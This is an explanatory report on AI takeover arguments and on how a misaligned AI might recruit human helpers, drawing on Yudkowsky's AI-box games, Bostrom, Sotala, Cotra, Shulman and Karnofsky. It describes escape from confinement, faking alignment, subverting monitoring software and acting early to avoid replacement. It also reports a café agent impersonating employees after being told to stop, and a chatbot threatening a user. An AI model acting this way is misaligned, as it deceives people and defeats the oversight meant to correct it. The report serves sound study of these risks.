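# Persuasion and Human Allies in AI Takeover Arguments

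## What does it mean for an AI to gain power through people?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over society and humans cannot take it back. Writers who think this is possible often assume that some people would help, because the AI had persuaded, paid, deceived or threatened them. The assumption matters because an AI is software and cannot by itself carry a box or sign a lease.

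An AI system that can only send and receive messages might need a building for its computers, a permit to run them, and a guard to carry out its plan. It can write to a letting agent, fill in the city's permit form, and advertise for a guard. But a person has to sign the lease, an official has to approve the form, and someone has to work the night shift. Any of them could refuse, ask who is writing, or mention the odd request to a colleague.

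Writers on AI takeover often assume that the AI can act only through messages. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a powerful AI that has no body of its own but can order materials and give directions to people, as anyone working remotely can.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of real businesses, has come fairly close to staging such a case. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company took a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) built on Anthropic's Claude model. Luna found contractors through Yelp and chose two full-time staff after telephone interviews. However, in Soha's *AI trong kinh doanh*, a Vietnamese report on the shop, co-founder Lukas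 Petersson says that his team signed the lease and helped when Luna had trouble with permits.

A second agent, Mona, runs a café for the company in Stockholm and got further with the paperwork. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs' own account, reports that Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the Swedish electronic identity. The police returned the first application because it included a sketch of a street that Mona had never seen, but they approved the revised one. So an AI has obtained staff and a permit by sending messages, though a company held the lease and paid the wages, and nobody was trying to stop it.

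### Misalignment, takeover and decisive strategic advantage

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. A chatbot that insults customers would be misaligned by that definition even if it had no goals. Takeover arguments need the narrower sense because a plan to gain power has to serve some goal.

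In this report, takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control over society that humans can no longer reverse. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, asks whether AIs could defeat humanity in the literal sense of killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and leaves out subtle manipulation. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other AI researchers, uses "takeover" to mean total human disempowerment. An AI could in principle gain irreversible control without violence, so this report's definition includes cases that Karnofsky's "defeat" would not.

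Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is broader. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report refers to systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) counts temporary losses of control as well as permanent ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a runaway program that wrecked a country's payment system would be a loss of control even if nobody had taken over.

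A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase its standard meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it refers to an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as sufficient depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy. An AI that ruined civilisation and was destroyed along with it would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage or taking over.

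### Ways of getting help

Karnofsky's essay lists several ways AIs could get people to help them: manipulation, deception, threats, and honest promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI might pay people or just ask them. These methods give people different reasons to help, which affects how long they keep helping.

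People help with a plain request because helping is their job or takes little effort. When Mona applied for a seating permit, for example, the police followed their procedure for applications.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or wants through communication, whether the content is true or false. The guard in the opening case might come to believe that the building deserves protection. As a real example, If Anyone Builds It cites the users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that tended to flatter users, after OpenAI switched it off. By the supplement's own account, the model was not trying to recruit anybody, so the episode illustrates how attached people can become but doesn't establish what a deliberate campaign would achieve.

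Deception is persuasion that works through a false belief, which may simply be about who is writing. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona wrote to city regulators under the names of two Andon Labs employees because it had reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name. Luna's interviews are a less clear case. Soha reports that Luna said it was an AI when candidates asked directly, but did not always volunteer the fact.

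Inducement gets people to cooperate by offering payment or another benefit, without changing their beliefs. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can offer people money to run errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes one agent offering $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick, and Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* found it unclear how far the agents acted without humans setting up the tasks. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people offering to work, but that count is weak evidence of how much work gets done.

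Coercion means getting people to cooperate by threatening them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told one user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, among other things. The message contained no demand, so it is an example of a threat but not of successful coercion.

Bostrom's list of AI "superpowers" includes social manipulation, the ability to get people to do what one wants by modelling and influencing them. The term covers cases on both sides of these distinctions.

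### Kinds of helper

A witting ally knows that an AI is seeking power and helps it anyway. Karnofsky imagines people who rent property and servers for AIs in return for an honest promise to treat them well later. An unwitting helper advances the plan without knowing that it exists or that an AI is behind it. If Mona had had a plan to gain power, the licensing officials who read its emails would have been unwitting helpers.

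Employees may know that an AI gives them instructions and still know nothing about its aims. The staff of the San Francisco shop take their tasks from Luna, but their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first worker the shop dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after the company told it to look up its own rules, and people then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An AI can thus direct someone's daily work while other people keep the power to hire and fire.

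A human proxy holds office, money or command and uses it as an AI wants. Karnofsky's examples are political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs, all cooperating under threat. A proxy can be witting or unwitting, because the term describes a person's position rather than what they know. A minister who follows an AI's advice on every decision, sincerely believing it is neutral, is an unwitting proxy.

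### What people can supply

The opening case required a signature, an approval and a person at the door. Taking control of a whole society would require more, and the scenarios rely on six things that people have and software lacks.

- Physical labour. Petersson says his businesses have no human "decision-makers", but, as Fortune (2026) notes, the AI still depends on people for tasks that require hands. Someone has to make the coffee.
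- Legal authority. People and companies can sign leases, hold licences and act as employers. Luna can choose a shop's stock and cannot be its tenant.
- Money held in a human name. Luna spends from a card that belongs to Andon Labs. In Karnofsky's scenario human allies own the AIs' headquarters on paper, which makes it hard for the authorities to notice anything wrong.
- Access to hardware. AIs run on machines in buildings that people can enter, and people can repair those machines, move them or unplug them.
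- Command of armed forces. Officers give orders that soldiers recognise, and soldiers decide whether to obey. Fisher, whose *Liberty by Design* deals with the automation of institutions, thinks most soldiers would refuse a direct order to fire on civilians.
- Permission to continue operating. An AI stays switched on because a developer, a customer or a government allows it to, and users who protest against a shutdown can influence that decision.

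Machines can already do part of the work on this list, and might do much more of it later.

### The argument in four premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe from misaligned AI into six premises and gave each a rough probability, arriving at about 5% by 2070. His fourth premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. His fifth is that the problem will grow to the full disempowerment of humanity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise keeps the claim that AIs will seek power apart from the claim that they will succeed, so that each can answer to its own evidence. The argument about human helpers belongs in the gap between the two. It grants that a misaligned AI seeks power and describes how the attempt might work:

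1. Power over the world needs human cooperation or a substitute for it.
2. A misaligned AI could obtain that cooperation.
3. It could do so before anyone stopped it.
4. It could keep what it had gained.

The first premise has two parts, which need different kinds of evidence. Political theory and history bear on whether power requires human cooperation, especially the record of what happened to rulers when officials and soldiers stopped obeying. In a modern version of the claim, Fisher argues that companies, governments and armies all need human labour to keep going, so people can bring an institution down by leaving it, and that full automation would remove this check. Whether a substitute for human cooperation exists is a question for engineering and economics, as is the date of self-sufficiency, the point at which AIs and robots can maintain and expand their own hardware without human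 labour. In the scenario Christiano considers most likely, AIs already run factories and data centres, do most of the monitoring of other AIs, and would fight any war. People in that world have handed over much of what an AI would otherwise have to win from them, and they did so for ordinary commercial reasons before anything went wrong. If such a substitute were complete, the argument for takeover would not need the second premise, and doubts about an AI's powers of persuasion would no longer count against takeover.

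The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from experiments that measure how far AI systems change people's minds and whether people follow a machine's instructions. Records of AI agents hiring or pressuring people add cases from outside the laboratory. How much any of this evidence shows depends on the size of the request. A barista who takes a job from an AI has agreed to make coffee for a wage, which is weak evidence about what an army officer would agree to. Analogies with human beings need similar care. *If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI confined to a computer with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Those bosses already had an organisation and a reputation for violence when they were imprisoned, so the comparison is more relevant to keeping a network than to building one from nothing.

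The evidence for assessing the third premise concerns detection and speed, including the history of conspiracies and how they came to light, how people behave when they discover that they have been working for something they dislike, and how well developers can notice misconduct and shut a system down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites research in which AI models have become better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when somebody is testing them, which affects how much warning developers would get. Cold Takes draws on civil wars and revolutions, which usually have warning signs, though people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. The means of recruitment also matters, because someone who helps under threat has a reason to go to the police, and someone who helps because of a lie may stop on learning the truth.

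Most of the evidence on the fourth premise again comes from history, from what happened to conquerors and usurpers after their first success and to the allies who had put them in power. The question is whether proxies keep obeying after the money runs out or the threats stop working. An AI that held a capital city for a week and then lost it would have met the first three premises but not the fourth. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters might survive by acquiring enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Protecting a territory this way would fall short of takeover, which requires control over a society.

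## How did social manipulation enter the takeover argument?

The claim that a misaligned AI could get people to help it goes back mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was arguing for it on a mailing list by 2002. His best-known early statement is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. In a draft from August, Yudkowsky (2006) remarks that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. One of the volume's two editors was Nick Bostrom, who later gave social manipulation its name.

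### The helper and the gatekeeper

In one passage of the chapter, Yudkowsky imagines how an AI that exists only as software could begin to act on the physical world. The AI designs a new kind of molecular machinery but needs someone to do the first laboratory work. It finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool with a suitable story, and that person receives some parcels and combines the contents as directed. The result is a crude device that the AI can instruct directly and use to build better ones. Yudkowsky guesses that all this might take about a week.

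The person in this story is an unwitting helper who does very little and needs no opinion about AI, and the AI soon has no more use for them. Once it can manufacture things quickly by itself, it does not need blackmail or economic pressure, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the engineering. Yudkowsky admits that the scenario is only something he thought of, and he expects that a much faster mind would find a better one. That is a fair defence against quibbles about the parcels, but a single helper is enough only because the manufacturing is fast. Without fast manufacturing, an AI would need workers and suppliers for as long as it took to build an industry.

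The early argument also included a gatekeeper, a person who could release a confined AI. People often responded to worries about AI by proposing to keep it on a sealed computer with only a text link to its programmers. Yudkowsky answered that "Humans are not secure" and that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one well beyond human intelligence, would talk somebody into releasing it. This is much harder than finding someone to accept a parcel, because the gatekeeper knows they are guarding an AI and has already decided not to release it. When people said they could simply refuse, he offered to play the AI himself.

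### The AI-box games

Two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other a gatekeeper who has sole power to release it. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays them a small sum. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced, but has to stay in the conversation. The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can provide one, and both players must treat it as real.

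Other rules restrict the AI player, who can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricks don't count either, since the gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape has not yet lost. The games test persuasion almost in isolation, since the AI player can offer rewards and make threats only within the fiction. The gatekeeper also may not consult friends during the game or make the AI convince an imaginary committee.

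Yudkowsky wrote most of this down only after the first two games. For those games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he kept to the AI's side of the rules anyway. Yudkowsky (2002) announced both games to the mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments*. The gatekeepers were Nathan Russell, who played in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean, who played in July with $20 at stake. Both let Yudkowsky out. *Shut up and do the impossible!*, a later essay, adds three more games against people who had offered him much larger stakes, such as $5,000. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

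The transcripts remain secret, as neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky defends the secrecy by saying that sceptics who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them. His one public hint is that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

People objected to the AI-box experiments from the start. On the mailing list, Michael Wiik asked what such a game could prove if the AI player might lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether anyone broke the rules and must personally announce the release. That addresses cheating by the AI player but doesn't explain to others why the gatekeeper gave way. In *about the ai box experiment*, a later online discussion, one commenter's main complaint was still that he had to take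 Yudkowsky's assurances on trust. Readers can't tell whether the winning argument would work on the guard of a real system or only on someone playing a game.

If the players reported honestly, the games refute the strong claim that nobody who had firmly resolved to keep the AI in could be talked out of it through text. But they are weak evidence of how often it would happen. On a standard statistical calculation, three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and the calculation assumes a random sample of people. These gatekeepers were far from random, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a safety measure and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He beat both of the early, confident gatekeepers and mostly lost when the stakes rose, but that pattern could be chance, since three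 wins placed at random among five games would include the first two 30% of the time.

When games by other players aren't announced beforehand, surprising results are more likely to reach the public than dull ones. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes a win for the AI in a game between two housemates, who typed from separate rooms. The protocol recommends announcing games publicly in advance, but they told only a few friends. Hal Finney, an early reader of the protocol, suggested also letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the person's resolve was.

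It is also unclear how a game result transfers to a real case. Releasing an imaginary AI costs the gatekeeper $10 and endangers nobody, which makes it easier to give in. But the AI player is only human, and a real gatekeeper might have to keep refusing for years. I see no way to weigh these differences from five results, which Yudkowsky himself calls "strictly anecdotal evidence". He suggested variants in which several gatekeepers have to agree, or can tell each other what the AI said in private. Those would be closer to how a company or an army guards something valuable, but he left them for others to run.

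### One power among six

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put social manipulation into a more general account of how an AI might take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the book's sixth chapter, lists six skills that would matter most:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
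- social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do;
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and again for escaping;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom calls such a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. To have the superpower of social manipulation, an AI would have to be substantially better at it than the world's governments, political parties, advertisers and intelligence services put together, along with any AIs working for them. Outselling every individual salesperson would not be enough. Two equally persuasive rival AIs would therefore both lack the superpower, however good they were at manipulating people.

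An AI with one of these skills might use it to get the others. The reading group's example is an AI that uses its skill at AI research to improve its own social skills. An AI with money could hire programmers, and one with devoted supporters could draw on their knowledge. But many of these exchanges depend on people's cooperation. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worried about an AI that made trillions by trading shares. Another replied that the world would permanently close its electronic markets and make everyone trade in person on paper rather than tolerate such dominance. If that is right, an AI with only an economic superpower would soon need some way to influence the people who write the rules.

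Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases, and people do less in each one. In the first, pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" and do most of the work of improving it. In the second, recursive self-improvement, the AI does most of that work itself and may develop whatever superpowers it still lacks. People still have to supply electricity and machines and leave the system running.

Social manipulation matters most in the third phase, covert preparation. The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to. Developers who believe the pretence help by not intervening. If the AI is confined, a gatekeeper might release it, or it might escape by hacking. In the fourth phase, overt implementation, the AI carries out its plan openly and without human help, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. This assumes that the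 AI is already self-sufficient and no longer needs people to run its power stations.

Apart from a possible gatekeeper, nobody in these four phases has to know that they are helping an AI gain power. The engineers are doing their jobs, and the AI needs most people not to notice what it is doing. This takes less persuasion than recruiting an army, but the AI has to stay undetected by the people best placed to catch it for the whole covert phase.

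### When a few capabilities are enough

Bostrom also thinks that a patient, careful agent with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence, or with skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas (*Superintelligence 8*). But most of the difficulty in a takeover comes from opponents, so this doesn't show what abilities an AI would need if it faced them.

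In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of his own 2018 book chapter, Sotala points out that superintelligence interests people because it has, "by assumption", the abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with those abilities would be just as worrying even if it were unimpressive at everything else. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he allows that there are probably more. The level of capability an AI would need depends on the defences it meets. In some positions no unusual ability is necessary, since a person authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

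Sotala also lowers the amount of power that should count as dangerous. He argues that a *major* strategic advantage is sufficient, meaning enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he defines as a risk of serious global damage with ten million or more deaths. An AI might act before it had a decisive strategic advantage to avoid being overtaken. Suppose it had a 10% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance after another year of preparation, but there was an 80% chance that a rival AI would move first and ruin the plan. Waiting would reduce its overall chance of success to 8% (20% × 40%), so it would do better to attack now, even though it would probably fail and might kill a great many people in the attempt.

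This makes social manipulation more important in one respect, because it no longer has to come as part of a superintelligence. An AI that was exceptional at influencing people but mediocre at science could be dangerous by itself. Sotala's table of possibilities lists social manipulation twice, as a source of power and as a means of escape.

In another respect, the revision makes manipulation less important, because people might free an AI without being manipulated. Sotala suggests that they could do so for profit, for criminal or terrorist purposes, on ethical grounds, because they are confident the system is safe, or because they are close to death and desperate. An AI could even be in charge while officially confined. He describes an AI that only advises a corporation but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against its advice. The managers have become its human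 proxies just because it gives good advice.

"Disjunctive" in the chapter's title means that any one of several routes would be enough for disaster. This is Sotala's reply to critics who find the standard takeover story too detailed to be likely. The reply is reasonable, but how much the extra routes raise the risk depends on how independent they are. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. If the same obstacle blocks all three, such as developers who are good at noticing misbehaviour, the total could be barely more than 10%. A major strategic advantage also supports a conclusion only about catastrophe, which can fall short of takeover, though Sotala adds that the disruption could make a later AI project fail even more badly.

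### From persuading to asking

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares. In the online supplement to their book, If Anyone Builds It, an AI gets help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, as it did with the person who received the parcels in the 2008 scenario. The only method the supplement adds is simply asking. The sealed computer is no longer important, because developers now connect their systems to the public, and the supplement treats any AI that can reach users or the internet as not really trapped.

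The supplement also cites real cases. In one, language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In another, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. As with the barista who takes a job from an AI, the request was small, since someone who goes to see a parade risks only an evening.

*If Anyone Builds It* also suggests that a superintelligent AI might need little human help, perhaps only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. The book's story about an AI named Sable depicts a similar scenario. Robots could do other work. The AI might gain control of them by hacking or by deceiving the people in charge, or companies might simply hand them over.

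### Does superintelligence imply superhuman persuasion?

All of these writers expect a superintelligent AI to be extremely good at influencing people. One justification comes from the definition of superintelligence, which usually means an ability far beyond the human level in nearly every kind of thinking. Yudkowsky insists that social skill is a kind of thinking, because it is "in the brain, not the liver". He complains that the word "superintelligence" makes people imagine a machine brilliant at chess or mathematics, when they should also imagine one that is "superhumanly persuasive".

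The inference is valid on that definition, but it doesn't establish what developers will build. An AI could surpass every human mathematician and programmer and still be only fairly good at reading a stranger's motives, so nobody could infer its persuasive ability from its mathematical ability. Such an AI would not be superintelligent, but Sotala's argument shows that it might still be dangerous.

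The alternative is to claim, as a fact about the world, that greater general intelligence tends to bring greater social power. Yudkowsky supports this by comparing species. No chimpanzee runs a company, and the whole range of human ability, from the village idiot to the statesman Otto von Bismarck, is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. This is good evidence that leading human beings takes at least roughly human intelligence, but weaker evidence about what happens further up the scale, where there are no examples. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power, and he wonders whether an AI might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because an AI could talk to people, while an elephant can't talk to mice.

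Third, the AI might acquire the skill on purpose, as in the example of an AI researcher that builds its own social abilities. It could learn a lot from the enormous written record of people persuading each other. If it also needed practice, it would have to practise on people, and some of those it failed to convince would remember the attempt.

Even an AI that was better at persuasion than any human might often fail, because success also depends on the person it is talking to. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky observes that when someone can't think of an argument that would convince them, this only shows that they haven't found one. That is true, but it gives no reason to think one exists. For some people and some requests, there may be no message that would work, and we would need experiments on persuasion and theory about its limits to learn how common those cases are.

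So a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than we are at persuading people, but it still might not be able to persuade a particular officer to hand over a weapon. An AI could, however, recruit the person with the parcels by offering an ordinary payment and a plausible cover story, as human criminals already do.

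## Would a misaligned AI need human allies?

Every AI system runs on hardware that people build and maintain. Miners dig out the high-purity quartz for silicon wafers, factory staff run the machines that etch the wafers into chips, and other people build the data centres, operate the power stations and replace parts that fail. If all this labour stopped, the electricity would fail and the AI would stop running. But needing people's labour is different from needing allies. The quartz miner works for a mining company and doesn't know what the chips will run, and the miner's work benefits a misaligned AI as much as a harmless one.

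How much deliberate human help a takeover would need therefore depends on how soon machines can do this work, and on whether the people doing it until then have to know what they are helping with.

### How far away is self-sufficiency?

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a test for self-sufficiency. A population of AIs passes if, were every human to die suddenly, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, using existing chips, robots, factories and power stations to build more. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, likes the test partly because AIs would have to pass it before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves.

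Passing it takes much more than keeping the existing computers switched on. Robots would have to keep repairing the power grid and the buildings. The AIs could run some extra copies of themselves on the same chips by making their code more efficient, but eventually they would need new chips, which would require mines, wafer plants, lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) and more power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short.

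The test depends on both what AIs can do and what people have handed over to them. An AI that knew how to maintain every power station could still fail the test if humans had kept that job, because there might be no robots available to take over. Cotra doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and their suppliers would profit from closing it. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few humans are.

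Forecasts of when AI might no longer need humans differ widely. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote in January 2026 that it would perhaps happen within five years, and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he allows a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee try to find out why their forecasts are so different.

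One reason is that Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI controlling them, in which case better AI would make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can heal, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He also remembers visiting a company six years earlier whose delivery robots already worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

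Lee's other doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that more intelligent AIs would work things out faster by trial and error. She adds that AIs might skip humanoid robots by inventing small, self-replicating technology closer to biology. Lee doesn't rule that out, but he thinks it could take decades to develop.

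A milestone less demanding than full automation may matter more for takeover. Cotra imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces who do whatever an AI tells them, using its expertise to carry out physical work. She suggests a few thousand such people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee guesses it would take tens of millions, because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If AIs need something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Even so, he agrees that a society run this way could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

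The number of robots is easier to estimate. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend. If robots become very useful and demand surges at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main obstacles are the time it takes to build factories and a shortage of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

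If a few million robot bodies are enough, as Cotra supposes, factories could supply them within a few years of such a surge. Replacing most of the world's manual workers would take longer. If manufacturers were making 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030 and doubled output every year, they would need a little over six more years to build a billion, even if none wore out. The surge in 2027 is only an assumption that Denain and Rivière make to start the calculation.

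Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that an economy with no need for human workers could double its output roughly every year. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026), describes how he starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and works out how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free. The calculation estimates how fast the economy would grow after full automation, but not when full automation will arrive. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

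### Letting people build the robots

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A misaligned AI would not have to recruit any of these people if their employers wanted the robots anyway.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought for many years about how a takeover might happen, builds a scenario on this point in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the scenario, the world's leading AIs all want to take over. They begin by gaining control of the computers they run on, including the software that people use to train and monitor them. After that they behave well. The monitoring software reports that everything is fine, and people conclude that they have solved alignment.

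The AIs then wait while governments that distrust each other build robot industries, and later robot armies, for fear of falling behind. Eventually somebody gives the army an order and it doesn't obey. By then the machines are so much stronger than anything under direct human control that nobody can stop them.

Like Bostrom's covert phase, this plan needs enormous human cooperation but no witting allies. The engineers, generals and ministers only have to believe that the AIs are safe, and they would already have strong commercial and military reasons to believe it. Staying quiet also protects the AIs, because there are a limited number of giant data centres and people know where they are.

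Patel objects that nobody would be naive enough to give a single AI control over all the robots. Shulman replies that AIs would have designed the robots' software and could have left weaknesses in all of it. Patel himself cites as a precedent the Turing Award lecture in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a programmer could hide a secret login. The example shows how hard it is to find a flaw put there by the person who built the system. But the AIs in this scenario would have a harder task than one programmer hiding one flaw, because they would have to keep up the deception for years, in many products, while rival companies and governments looked for problems.

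Shulman calls the position of AIs planning a revolt "astonishingly difficult", because training constantly pushes them to do work that people will rate highly. For example, if their developers ask for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, they have to produce a good one. When Patel asked how likely a forcible takeover was, Shulman said one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

The AIs' chance of staying hidden depends heavily on how long they have to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 5% chance each year of discovering the plot. The AIs would have about a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten years, which is roughly how long they would need on Cotra's forecast. Over Lee's fifty years, their chance would fall to about 8%.

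### Acting early, with fewer allies

Some AIs might prefer to act early because a rival could move first, as Sotala argues. Shulman adds that developers could replace them with a newer generation that has different goals, and that the risk of discovery keeps growing. But an AI that acts early reveals itself while people still control the power supply and chip factories. It would need people to shelter its servers and build things for it, and they would probably notice that they were helping an AI against everyone else.

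Shulman argues that the more capable a misaligned AI could make its human allies, the fewer it would need. His example is the American military in the two Iraq wars. He recalls a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1 in the initial battles and attributes much of it to accurate weapons. An AI that greatly improved an ally's targeting and military intelligence could make a modest army strong enough to deter any other country from attacking. The ally could then build robots and factories under that protection, and the AI would gradually need the ally less.

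If an AI makes each soldier ten times as effective, 100,000 soldiers can fight a campaign that would normally take a million. This arithmetic works badly for jobs that require somebody to be in a particular place, such as Lee's mine in Chile. An AI with one small, formidable ally could win every battle and still run short of chips because the rest of the world had stopped selling to it. Shulman accepts that dependence on supply chains would constrain AIs that revealed themselves early, but he thinks it is valuable mainly because it gives governments something to regulate beforehand.

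An AI with stronger allies needs fewer people to take its side, but it still needs nearly as many workers. Most of them could be ordinary employees who never chose a side, as long as someone kept paying them and trade continued.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could overpower humanity through numbers even if none of them were more intelligent than a capable human. In his Cold Takes essay, he assumes that developers produce an AI around 2036 that can do anything a person could do working remotely. Training the AI takes about 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Equivalently, the computers that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year.

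That would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, more than 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running themselves more cheaply.

Karnofsky also posted the essay on the EA Forum, where readers questioned the calculation. One said that a developer who had spent 99% of its budget on training could afford very few copies. On Karnofsky's figures, the remaining 1% would pay for about 3 million. Karnofsky replied that investors who had risked a fortune on a speculative project would surely put in as much again once it had succeeded, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. That seems right, although the huge population would then arrive somewhat later than the first AI. Another reader asked why the copies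 would cooperate, since even small differences between their goals might set them against each other. Karnofsky said the answer wasn't clear, but that AIs developed by very similar methods had a reasonable chance of sharing goals.

The larger problem, which neither objection addresses, is that 300 million AIs working remotely still couldn't do physical work themselves. Karnofsky recognises that people could respond to a revolt by attacking or switching off the few sites that hold most of the servers. His solution is an "AI headquarters", a property where AIs could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. It could start small, grow as the AIs earned money, and eventually spread over several sites, some underground.

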